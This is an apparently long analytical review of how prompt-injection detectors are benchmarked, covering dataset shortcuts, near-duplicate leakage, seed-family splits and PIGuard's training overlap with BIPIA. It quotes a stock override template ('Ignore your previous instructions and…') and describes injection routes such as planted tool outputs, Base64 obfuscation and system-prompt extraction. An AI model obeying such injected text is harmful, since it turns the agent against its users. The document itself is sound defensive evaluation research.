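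A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. InjecAgent is the only dataset in the pool with attacks that plant commands in a tool's response, so a feature that responds to those commands would lose its weight without InjecAgent, even though it describes the attack itself. Weight can also shift between two features that carry almost the same information from one training run to the next, which leaves one with low retention but doesn't change the classifier's behaviour. And because the score is a minimum, adding datasets to the pool can't raise it if the full coefficients stay the same. It would therefore be more accurate to describe these features as dependent on one dataset than to call them shortcuts.

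Fomin also uses retention to explain individual decisions, multiplying each feature's contribution to the score by its retention r_j so that dataset-dependent features rank lower. The top 20 features changed for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The demoted features had much lower retention than the promoted ones, but that follows from the multiplication. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

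### Do the shortcuts cause the gap?

If the 14 features caused the gap, removing them should improve performance on new datasets. Removing them changed AUC from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that the classifier then relies on other features that carry overlapping information, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

The experiment is weaker evidence in either direction than it first seems. The main text describes the 0.1 points as a change in pooled AUC, but according to the appendix it is a change in the average AUC on the mixed-class datasets. Most of the 14 features came from single-class sources, so the measurement left out the test sets where removing those features would probably matter most. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites Fomin as finding that the shortcuts do not causally account for the gap. The result supports only the narrower claim that the classifier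 can rank prompts in mixed-class datasets equally well without these 14 features. The classifier could still be using hundreds of other features to recognize the source.

Fomin also tried seven remedies. The changes below appear to be in accuracy on held-out datasets. All except the last are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a dataset-identity classifier | +0.4 |
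| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting each prompt by 1/(size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weighting each prompt by 1/√(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero, Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to closing the gap. Fomin compares them with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but the gap in accuracy is larger. The Llama probe's accuracy was at least 94.5% on five of the six official test sets, but averaged 81.8% under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation.

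The second remedy, removing the 16 directions that identify datasets, is the most informative. A direction is a weighted combination of activations. These 16 also help to detect attacks, since they held about 9.2% of the attack classifier's weight, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Removing them raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 of the 4,096 dimensions at random changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average.

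Fomin takes this as a sign that information about the dataset and information about attacks partly overlap. But some overlap is unavoidable in this pool, even for a perfect detector. A classifier can tell AdvBench from Dolly, a collection of everyday questions and tasks, by looking for harmful requests, because only AdvBench has them. The measured overlap could reflect legitimate signs of attack, shortcuts, or both.

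The failure of the remedies isn't strong evidence about the cause either, because such methods often fail. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training on image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did at least as well. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) recommends limiting the model's complexity instead, and choosing how much to limit it by leaving out one domain at a time. Fomin's seven remedies do not include this. *Prompted to Discriminate* prompts the language model to classify the input before a probe reads its activations. This makes attacks and benign prompts easier to separate across datasets, but the paper does not claim to remove the gap.

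None of the seven remedies supplies the missing benign Mosscap prompts, and no weighting can create them. A developer could make some by putting Mosscap's system prompt in front of ordinary questions, much as Chow and colleagues mixed app stores within both classes. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) did something similar for an attack-only collection of emails, using a language model to rewrite each of 272 attack emails without the injection. A classifier then can't infer the class from the source, but the rewriting may introduce a new artifact, because only the benign emails have passed through the language model.

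Changing the prompts gives more direct evidence of what a probe uses. Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the wording and length, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Their probes correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased a sample of them without changing their meaning, the share rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes were responding to form as well as content. Each probe was trained on two datasets, which makes such a shortcut much easier to learn than with Fomin's 16 or 17.

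### Gaps within mixed datasets

Recognising the source cannot explain the largest gap in accuracy, which was on jayavibhav. Attacks make up 49.7% of that dataset, so a probe that only recognised the source would reach at most 50.3%, by labelling every prompt benign. The probe trained with jayavibhav included reached 94.5% and must have used differences between attacks and benign prompts within the dataset. With jayavibhav left out of training, accuracy was 69.1%, so the probe missed many of those differences when it trained only on other datasets.

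They could be artifacts that affect only one class of this dataset, like the missing full stops in the toy example, or real signs of attack that the other datasets lack. They could also reflect a different definition of what counts as malicious. For example, BIPIA is a set of documents with planted instructions. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, dropped several of its attack categories because the planted text is only a harmless request, such as for a book recommendation, and a detector is arguably right to let that pass. Fomin's probe was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA under LODO. If the pool includes these categories, some of the errors may be disagreements about the label.

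Fomin reports that the average gap between cross-validation and LODO is 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, and takes this to confirm that single-class datasets do not drive the gap. The result does show that the gap also occurs on mixed test sets. But the classifier was still trained on the single-class datasets, and could have learned rules from them that fail on mixed datasets. Training only on the mixed datasets would test this.

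The corresponding figure with BIPIA included, 41.1 points, cannot be right if it refers to the same probe. Accuracy on BIPIA is 63.1%, so the gap there is at most 36.9 points, and the weighted average over all six datasets would be at most about 21 points.

### Ranking scores from different classifiers

Part of the gap in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. Because AUC can't be computed on a single-class test set, Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers and ranked them together. Cross-validation also combines classifiers, but those have all trained on nearly the same mixture, so their scores should be on similar scales.

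In an invented example, one classifier scores the attack in its test set 0.4 and the benign prompt 0.1, while another, tested on a different dataset, scores its attack 0.9 and its benign prompt 0.6. Each orders its own pair correctly, for an AUC of 1. Pooling the scores puts the first attack (0.4) below the second benign prompt (0.6), so only three of the four attack-benign pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) warn in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* that this effect can bias pooled AUC by an arbitrarily large amount.

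Holding out a single-class dataset can produce such a shift by itself. Removing Mosscap lowers the share of attacks in the training data from 46.7% to 41.1%, and removing Dolly raises it to 51.6%. Classifiers tend to give lower scores when a smaller share of their training data is attacks, so the attacks in Mosscap would score too low and the benign prompts in Dolly too high. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) demonstrates the effect on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5. Holding out one example at a time gave logistic regression an average AUC of 0.23. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias, though other changes in scale can remain.

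Fomin's appendix on thresholds suggests that they do. The threshold with the highest F1 was 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset, and 0.73 on jayavibhav. The BIPIA result is weak evidence, because 95% of its prompts are attacks and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98. Only 37% of deepset's prompts are attacks, and flagging everything there gives an F1 of 0.54, yet the 0.01 threshold still improved F1 by 8 points over a threshold of 0.5. This indicates that this classifier's scores were too low overall.

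A detector can rank examples well on new data even when its threshold no longer fits. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector on Enron emails and found AUCs of at least 0.9996 on several other collections when it cut every document to 100 words. For documents of natural length, the threshold needed adjusting. A user who can label some local data could make that adjustment without retraining, but a user who installs the detector with a fixed threshold will get worse results.

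A small neural network on the same activations had almost the same average accuracy under LODO as the linear probe (80.1% against 81.8%), but a lower pooled AUC (0.841 against 0.912). Differences in scale between the 17 networks would produce this pattern, although the two measures can also diverge for other reasons, since accuracy depends on a single threshold.

Differences in score scale don't explain the whole gap, though. Within single mixed datasets, where one classifier produces all the scores, AUC under LODO ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. On jayavibhav, choosing the best threshold improved F1 by less than one point, so most of the 25-point drop in accuracy probably occurred because the classifier failed to separate the classes. *Latent Undertow* averaged separate AUCs instead of pooling the scores and still found a gap of 8 points. Comparing the average AUC on the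 mixed datasets under both protocols would show how much pooling contributes, but Fomin reports this average only for LODO.

### Too harsh or too lenient

LODO can measure a detector's performance without data that its developer already has or could easily get. For example, InjecAgent is the pool's only source of attacks through software tools, and anyone building a detector for agents that use tools would include it. A company that screens its own email can also train on samples of that email, so the 17.4% false alarm rate on Enron is probably too high for that company.

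LODO can also be too lenient, because related datasets stay in the training set. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain harmful requests. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on these two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Much of AdvBench's 90.8% accuracy under LODO therefore seems to depend on training on HarmBench. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about one point, and accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other indirect injections were also held out.

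Copies can also make the test too easy. Fomin searched for prompts that occur in more than one dataset and found that 10.5% were exact duplicates, all of them benign. LODO does not eliminate the leakage from this overlap, although Fomin writes that it does. If a prompt occurs in both Dolly and OpenOrca, holding out Dolly leaves the OpenOrca copy in training. Fomin also concludes that removing the duplicates would widen the gap, which is plausible because the copies help the classifier on supposedly new benign prompts. LODO keeps copies within a dataset together, whereas cross-validation scatters them, so some of the gap may come from rewritten versions of the same attack. The audit did not count these, but a split by source prompt would isolate them.

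Fomin acknowledges that LODO results depend on which datasets are used. If the datasets were constructed in the same way, LODO understates how much performance will fall in use. If they don't resemble real traffic, the estimate can err in either direction. Fomin recommends choosing datasets that cover different kinds of attack and formatting, and using a dataset-identity classifier as a sanity check. That check can reveal datasets that are nearly interchangeable, but it cannot rule out an artifact they share, such as the phrasing of one language model.

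## Prompt-injection benchmarks: keeping rewritten copies together

Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents copies within a dataset from appearing in both the training and test data, but it also removes everything else the detector could have learned from that dataset. A milder test draws training data from every dataset and puts each attack on the same side of the split as its rewritten versions. It measures how well a detector handles new attacks from familiar sources. Rewritten versions are hard to find because two prompts can contain the same request without sharing a word.

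### How one attack becomes many rows

Benchmark builders create more attacks by inserting different requests into one template, such as "Ignore your previous instructions and…", and by having a language model paraphrase existing attacks. They also encode attacks, for example by replacing letters with similar-looking digits or by converting the text to Base64, which makes it unreadable to people. Long documents are another source of related rows, because builders split them into chunks and make each chunk a separate row.

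When these methods are combined, the number of copies multiplies. An attack with three paraphrases gives four texts, and adding three encoded versions of each text makes 16 rows. Under an 80/20 random split, if one of those rows is in the test set, the training set practically always contains another version of the same attack.

### Searching for near-duplicates

The usual search breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping fragments of a fixed length. The five-character shingles of "ignore" are "ignor" and "gnore". Shingles can also be runs of words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. For sets of shingles A and B,

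J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A 100-character prompt has 96 five-character shingles. Changing one character in the middle replaces five of them, so if no shingle repeats, the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct shingles and their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.90. Replacing an eight-letter word with an entirely different one of the same length changes 12 shingles and lowers J to 84/108, or 0.78, so a search with a cut-off of 0.8 would miss the rewritten copy. In the 28-character prompt "ignore previous instructions", changing one character in the middle lowers J to 0.66.

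Comparing every pair of texts is slow, since 12,111 prompts form about 73 million pairs. MinHash speeds up each comparison by reducing a text's shingles to a short list of numbers, called a signature:

1. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number for each text.
3. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, which gives a signature of 100 numbers.

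The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, J. The smallest number across both texts is equally likely to come from any of their shingles, and the two texts' smallest numbers match only if it comes from a shingle they share. The fraction of matching positions in two signatures therefore estimates J. With 100 hash functions and a J of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04.

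Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing most pairs at all. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two texts only if they have at least one identical band. For texts with similarity s, a given band matches with probability s^r, so all b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b. Hence

P(the program compares the pair) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, the probabilities are:

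| Similarity of the two texts | Probability of a comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

This setting finds nearly every pair with a similarity of 0.8 but also most pairs at 0.6, so the program still has to check each match's actual similarity and discard those below the cut-off. Using 10 bands of 10 numbers would let through only 6% of the pairs at 0.6 but miss about a third of those at 0.8.

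Finally, the program joins matching texts into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and C have little in common.

Shingles capture shared spelling, so this search misses translations, thorough paraphrases and encoded versions. *Gate AI*, which uses this search, acknowledges that such versions could end up on both sides of a split and proposes adding embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Comparing embeddings can link an attack to its paraphrase and, if the model is multilingual, to its translation. Encoded text usually has to be decoded first.

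Embeddings also link prompts that were written independently but mean almost the same thing, such as two people's requests that a chatbot reveal its system prompt. Grouping these prompts makes the test stricter, but it then measures performance on new kinds of attack rather than on new examples of known kinds. The right similarity threshold depends on which of these the developer wants to measure.

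### Ordinary and grouped folds at Gate AI

In May 2026, the AI and blockchain company Constellation Network announced a prompt-injection detector called Gate AI and published its own evaluation. The data consist of 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks, and roughly 73% of the prompts are attacks. The company ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once assigning individual prompts to folds at random and once keeping each cluster of near-duplicates in the same fold. The difference in F1 between the two runs is meant to show how much near-duplicates inflate the score.

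The company does not publish that difference in either the evaluation or the announcement, Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026). The published F1 of 97.4%, at a false positive rate of 1%, comes from the ordinary folds.

Every prompt in the data fits in one chunk, so the grouped run could only keep together the near-duplicates that the shingle search found. If the search found few, the two runs were practically the same, and a difference near zero would be no evidence against leakage through paraphrases. *Gate AI* notes that the comparison is uninformative when there are no clusters, but it does not report how many prompts were in clusters, so readers cannot tell whether the comparison was informative here.

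Constellation Network reports an F1 of 94.6% for the leave-one-dataset-out test, which also keeps copies from the same dataset on the same side of the split. Splitting copies between training and test data therefore probably adds no more than roughly 2.8 points to F1. Even 2.8 points would matter, because if precision stayed at 99.6%, an F1 of 94.6% would mean the detector missed 10% of attacks instead of 4.6%. The engineers retrained only the detector's final classifier for this test, so the result wouldn't show whether an earlier stage had trained on the benchmark prompts.

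An earlier revision of the evaluation used grouped folds without balancing the classes, so its results combined the effect of leakage with the effect of differing proportions of attacks. Consider a hypothetical detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, tested on two folds of equal size. If 90% of one fold and 20% of the other are attacks, its F1 scores are 0.97 and 0.88, an average of 0.93. If both folds have 55% attacks, the same detector scores 0.95 on each. Grouping can therefore appear to lower F1 even when copies have no effect. Pooling the predictions before calculating F1 would remove this effect, but the classifiers would still have trained on different proportions of attacks.

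The current version balances the folds as well as it can without breaking up clusters. *Gate AI* goes too far in claiming that the difference between the ordinary and grouped scores then reflects only leakage. Grouped folds remove whole clusters of copies from training, while ordinary folds usually leave some members of each cluster in, so the detector learns from fewer distinct prompts under grouped folds. That can lower the grouped score and make the leakage look larger than it is.

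The company also cites a test with shuffled labels, in which the detector's AUC was 0.515, close to chance. *Gate AI* describes scoring the existing predictions against the shuffled labels, which would give a result near chance whatever the detector had memorised. Constellation Network instead describes retraining the final classifier on shuffled labels. This can expose some errors but not near-duplicates, because shuffling gives the copies of an attack unrelated labels, so a model gains nothing by remembering them. Giving all the copies in a cluster the same random label would solve this, because a model could then beat chance under ordinary folds by recognising copies.

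### Splitting by seed family

Benchmark builders who create rewritten copies of prompts can record which original each copy came from instead of searching for it later. Shire and Kim (2026) did this in *PIDS-Bench* for a collection of 35,000 prompts. They grouped each original prompt with all its paraphrases and obfuscated versions, then assigned each group as a whole to training, validation or test.

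A seed-family split can keep an attack and its Base64 version together even though they share no shingles. But it can't link copies that already existed when the builder collected the data, such as slightly different versions of one attack in two public datasets. Shire and Kim therefore also removed exact copies and near-duplicates.

They trained three detectors. One is a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and the others are DistilBERT and DeBERTa, two small pretrained language models. The table gives the detectors' results at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

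| Measure | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, main test set | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| F1, main test set without template-derived prompts | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Recall, obfuscated attacks | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| F1, medical, legal, financial and code prompts | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| False positive rate, main test set | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| False positive rate, public prompts on security topics | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
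| False positive rate, benign prompts written to resemble attacks | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| False positive rate, reformatted benign prompts | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |

The high recall on obfuscated attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because the training set contains the same kinds of obfuscation. The template-derived prompts are easier than the rest (DeBERTa's F1 on them is 0.997), even though no family appears in both the training and test sets. GPT-4o-mini generated these prompts from similar instructions, so prompts from different families still resemble one another.

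False alarms are the more serious problem. The public prompts on security topics are 872 real questions and instructions that Shire and Kim selected from three open collections for subjects such as security and system prompts. DeBERTa flagged nearly a third of them, compared with 1.2% of the benign prompts in the main test set. None of the three detectors could reach an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of these prompts, at any threshold. DeBERTa's lowest false positive rate with an F1 that high averaged 22.6%.

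These figures show that a detector can score 0.988 on a split that keeps each seed family entirely in training or entirely in test, and still be unusable for people who write about security. They don't measure how much the seed-family split corrected, because the two sets of benign prompts also differ in subject. Measuring that would require testing the same detectors on a random split of the same 35,000 prompts.

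Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors rely on words and structures that attacks share with legitimate security discussions. A simple list of suspicious phrases behaved similarly, matching 22.9% of the difficult benign prompts but only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test set.

The origin of the training data may also contribute. About half the attacks come from three collections of prompt injections, while most benign prompts come from four collections of general instructions and conversations. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every benign prompt, but the attacks from public collections seem to have kept their original wording. If so, a classifier that perfectly recognised GPT-4o-mini's style could flag every other prompt and catch 61% of the test attacks with no false alarms, for an AUC of 0.81. A seed-family split can't remove this artifact because the artifact affects every family.

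Adding difficult benign examples to the training set nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but many remained on the public prompts. The added examples helped mainly with similar text, so testing only on such text would have made the problem look solved.

Shire and Kim's check for overlap between the public security prompts and the training set could also miss shared prompts. Two of the three open collections supplied benign training prompts too. They searched for exact matches, but GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the training prompts, so the search would find nothing even if the same original appeared in both sets. Any such overlap would probably make the measured false positive rate too low, so it doesn't weaken their main finding.

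### Matching benign prompts to attacks

Changing the pool of prompts can remove artifacts that would remain under any train-test split. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) sorted attacks by four languages and eight categories, such as overriding instructions and extracting hidden information. Each of the 32 resulting cells should contain attacks and benign prompts of similar topic, format and length. The final corpus of 5,000 prompts fills 31 of them. Within each language, between 50% and 56% of the prompts are attacks, so language alone is almost useless for predicting the label.

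Corll trained a linear classifier on fragments of three to five characters and tested it on 524 other prompts. It caught 96.0% of the attacks and flagged 31 of the 276 benign prompts (11.2%). Prompt Guard 2, a small language model from Meta, caught 44.4% of the same attacks and flagged 5.1% of the benign prompts. Corll concludes that the arrangement of the data can matter more than the size of the model. But the comparison partly measures an advantage in training data, because only the linear classifier was trained on data that Corll had collected for the same categories and languages as the test set.

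An experiment that varied the mix of matched and unmatched training data gives better evidence for matching. Average F1 was 0.837 with only matched data, 0.819 with equal amounts of each, and 0.788 with only unmatched data. F1 also rose from 0.835 to 0.926 between two versions of the matched corpus, but Corll measured those scores on different test sets.

Matching alone doesn't prevent leakage. Corll found that 18.6% of the evaluation data overlapped with the unmatched training set, and 7% with an early matched one. Later versions set the test prompts aside first and compare hashes of the texts before every run. Like PrimeVul's hashes, these catch only identical texts.

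The classifier also flagged 51.9% of 2,386 benign documents that discuss or quote attacks, such as security white papers, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Training on benign prompts that match the attacks in category, language and length isn't enough for a classifier to distinguish using an attack from quoting one, especially when it uses only short fragments of text.

### Holding out a family of attacks

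Leave-one-attack-family-out testing is stricter than keeping rewritten copies on the same side of the split. The developer removes all examples of one kind of attack from training, tests on them, and repeats this for each kind. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean recall of 99.98% and no false positives in such a test.

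AdvGuard is designed to detect attempts to extract a system prompt. A language model first scores each message separately. AdvGuard then uses embeddings to link each message to the most similar earlier one in the session, and a neural network classifies unusually large or closely linked groups. Programs that extract system prompts often try many versions of the same request, so AdvGuard treats near-duplicates as a sign of attack.

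In the paper's main tests on single messages, the benign and malicious prompts come from different sources. The benign prompts are school maths problems, film-review sentences, reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and the benign part of WildJailbreak, a collection that also contains jailbreaks. The attacks come from the prompt sets of four attack programs. A separate test does use WildJailbreak's attacks, but its benign prompts are maths problems.

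If the test on unseen families uses these benign collections too, removing a family changes only the attack examples. A classifier that had learned to recognise maths problems, film reviews and the other benign sources, and flagged everything else, would catch any new family and raise no false alarms. A recall of 99.98% would then show only that the unseen attacks resemble the known attacks more than they resemble the benign collections, not that AdvGuard recognises attempts to extract a system prompt.

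Results for AdvGuard's first stage show how much the choice of benign data can matter. Used alone, this stage had a false positive rate of at most 1.2% in five tests on single messages, but 11.5% on OASST1 and 18.3% on WildChat, two collections of real conversations. Its recall also fell, from at least 95% to 69%. The benign data can't explain that drop, but the attacks were different too.

The complete detector did much better on conversations, with 100% recall and false positive rates between 1.3% and 3.4%. This is Nayan and colleagues' strongest evidence, because people's follow-up questions also resemble one another, and AdvGuard has to distinguish them from repeated attacks. But few ordinary conversations consist of repeated questions about a chatbot's instructions. A customer who keeps asking a support bot about its refund rules would be a harder case.

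A better test would hold out a family of attacks together with benign prompts from the same source and on the same subject. Corll's cells allow this because removing every cell for extracting hidden information would remove both the attacks and their benign counterparts from training. The false positive rate on those benign prompts would then show whether a detector can distinguish an ordinary question about hidden instructions from an attempt to obtain them.

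## Released injection detectors: checking benchmarks against training data

Many teams download a finished detector instead of training one. They can't regroup its training data or hold out a dataset, because the developer has already made those choices. If a benchmark overlaps with one detector's training data, that detector has an advantage over the others. Users can confirm the overlap only by searching the training data.

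In November 2025, the company Mozilla.ai tested several detectors on emails and tables from BIPIA, the collection of documents with planted instructions. Its article, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, concluded that the detector PIGuard was effective, since it caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. The article described the task as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the detectors' training, but its developers had trained PIGuard on part of BIPIA. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which introduced PIGuard under its earlier name, lists 558 BIPIA documents with attacks and 558 without in the training data.

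Mozilla.ai's test also had an artifact. All the attacks were in emails and tables from BIPIA, and all the benign examples came from WildGuardMix, a collection of chatbot prompts. A rule that flagged every email and table would have scored perfectly, so the test couldn't show whether PIGuard lets harmless emails through.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026; not the Liu who developed PIGuard) re-examined the recommendation in a study of fifteen released detectors and two general-purpose language models that act as judges. Each judge receives the user's request and some text, and answers whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for.

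### Replaying correct tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email search or a bank transfer. A detector can screen each tool's output before the agent reads it. Testing such a detector requires tool outputs known to be benign and others known to contain an attack.

Liu obtained both from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 tasks in office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. For every task, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, supplied the sequence of tool calls that solves it. They also marked places in the data where an attacker could plant text. Liu's procedure has three steps:

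1. Run the correct tool calls in the original environment and record each output. The environment contains no attacks, so every output is benign.
2. Plant an attack in every marked place and run the same calls again.
3. Label an output as injected if it differs from the recorded output of the same call, and as benign if it doesn't.

No language model takes part, so an agent's mistakes cannot affect the outputs. Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attack text. It failed because AgentDojo breaks long lines when it formats an output. For one of the attack templates, the search labelled every output as benign, so correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

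The clean replay produced 339 outputs. Repeating the second and third steps with three attack templates gave 432 injected outputs and 585 benign ones.

τ-bench, the second agent benchmark, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It comes with correct tool calls but no places for attacks, so Liu added attack instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 1,533 benign and 584 injected outputs. The BIPIA test has 1,200 clean documents and 2,435 with attacks.

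The two classes in the AgentDojo comparison contain different kinds of tool output, a flaw that Liu does not discuss. Three replays of 339 outputs make 1,017 rows, so the 585 benign rows must be about 195 outputs counted three times. These outputs stayed the same when an attack was planted. The other 144 changed, and their clean versions are missing from the benign class.

PIGuard also does worse on the missing versions. Based on the published rates, it wrongly flags about 61 of those 144 clean outputs (42%), compared with 39 of the 195 (20%). The τ-bench and BIPIA tests avoid this problem because they use all the clean outputs as benign examples.

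### Rankings that do not carry over

The table shows the share of attacks that six of the detectors and both judges caught at a 1% false positive rate. The second column shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that a detector would block at its default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's benign outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
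|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

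PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of detectors:

rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the detectors identically and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. AgentDojo and BIPIA put 53 of them in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so the correlation is 0.01. Choosing between two of these detectors by their BIPIA scores would therefore work about as well on AgentDojo as choosing at random.

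PIGuard's training on BIPIA does not explain the low correlation, which is still only 0.12 when PIGuard is excluded from the published scores. Detection rankings on the two agent benchmarks are also only weakly correlated, at 0.28. With fifteen detectors, none of the correlations between detection rankings is statistically significant, so this study could have missed a moderate relationship. Rankings by false positive rate on clean tool outputs were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks.

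The 95.1% and 2.1% figures should be compared with care because each uses its own threshold. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard catches 92.6% of BIPIA attacks and 73.1% of AgentDojo attacks, with false positive rates of 0.2% and 20.0% respectively. It gives some harmless outputs scores as high as those it gives attacks, including the maximum of 1.00 for a bank's confirmation that a password has changed.

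Lowering the false positive rate to 1% means raising the threshold above almost all of those harmless outputs, and most attacks then fall below it too. One percent of 585 rows is about six, so if each harmless output appears three times, one or two outputs determine the threshold. Liu's 95% interval for PIGuard, 0.0% to 4.4%, is calculated as if the repeated rows were separate examples, so it is probably too narrow. With five other attack templates, PIGuard caught 7.9% of attacks. The exact figure is uncertain, but PIGuard did poorly on both sets of templates.

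Liu also chose each threshold on the same benign examples used to measure the false positive rate. This favours the detectors, because a real user has to set the threshold beforehand on other data. Fomin's results for held-out datasets suggest that a threshold suited to one source may not suit another.

### The overlap between PIGuard and BIPIA

PIGuard's developers publish its training data, so Liu could audit it. Liu removed differences in spacing and capitalisation, then searched the data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean document.

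| BIPIA attacks found in PIGuard's training data | From BIPIA's training half | From BIPIA's test half |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 65 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Code | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Among the clean documents, the search found 31% of the emails, 22% of the code samples and 0.3% of the tables.

Liu also counted 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in the training data, which matches the number in Li and Liu's paper. PIGuard's developers kept to the benchmark's split between training and test attacks. Liu's main results use only test-half attacks, so the 95.1% does not come from repeating any of the attack strings in the audit. Including the training half raised the score by only 2.8 points, to 97.9%.

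The difference is small because the two halves are so similar. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed 50 types of attack with five instructions each for *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, and randomly assigned half the types to the training set and half to the test set. Both halves cover the same five broad categories. One category, for instance, makes the model's answer hard to read, using anagrams or deliberate misspellings in the training set and reversed text or Base64 in the test set. The researchers inserted every attack at the beginning, middle or end of the same kinds of document.

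Holding out the test half therefore checks whether PIGuard recognises new BIPIA attacks in familiar contexts. This is worth testing, but the result is little evidence of how PIGuard handles tool outputs from a bank or a calendar. Searching the training data for copied attacks would not reveal this problem, because the search finds none from the test half.

Liu's test seems to have held out attacks but not documents, because its 1,200 clean documents match BIPIA's full count of 100 emails, 1,000 tables and 100 code samples. If the test did use all of BIPIA's documents, the audit's percentages imply that about 56 of them were in PIGuard's training data. That is less than 5%, too few for copied documents to explain much of the score.

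Training on BIPIA may also have taught PIGuard what kinds of request the benchmark labels as attacks. One BIPIA category consists of requests to do an unrelated and often harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and none of the other approaches Liu compared caught more than 20%. Biswas excluded several kinds of harmless BIPIA request, and Liu told the judges not to flag ordinary requests between people. Part of PIGuard's lead may therefore come from differing definitions of an attack.

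The audit shows the overlap but doesn't measure how much it raised the score. The 1,116 inputs make up only about 1.5% of PIGuard's training data. Researchers could measure their effect directly by using the published data to retrain the detector without them.

### Attacks that PIGuard had and had not seen

One simple explanation of leakage is that a detector memorises the wording of attacks and recognises it later. Liu could test this because PIGuard's training data also include 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, the same instructions that Liu had planted in τ-bench's product names. They appeared in 111 short training prompts, each pairing an attack with a generic task, whereas the test placed them inside structured shop records.

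PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the nine absent attacks. It probably did not rely mainly on memorised wording, because it would then have caught most of the first group and few of the second. It missed nearly half of the first group, so having an attack's wording in the training data was not enough to ensure detection.

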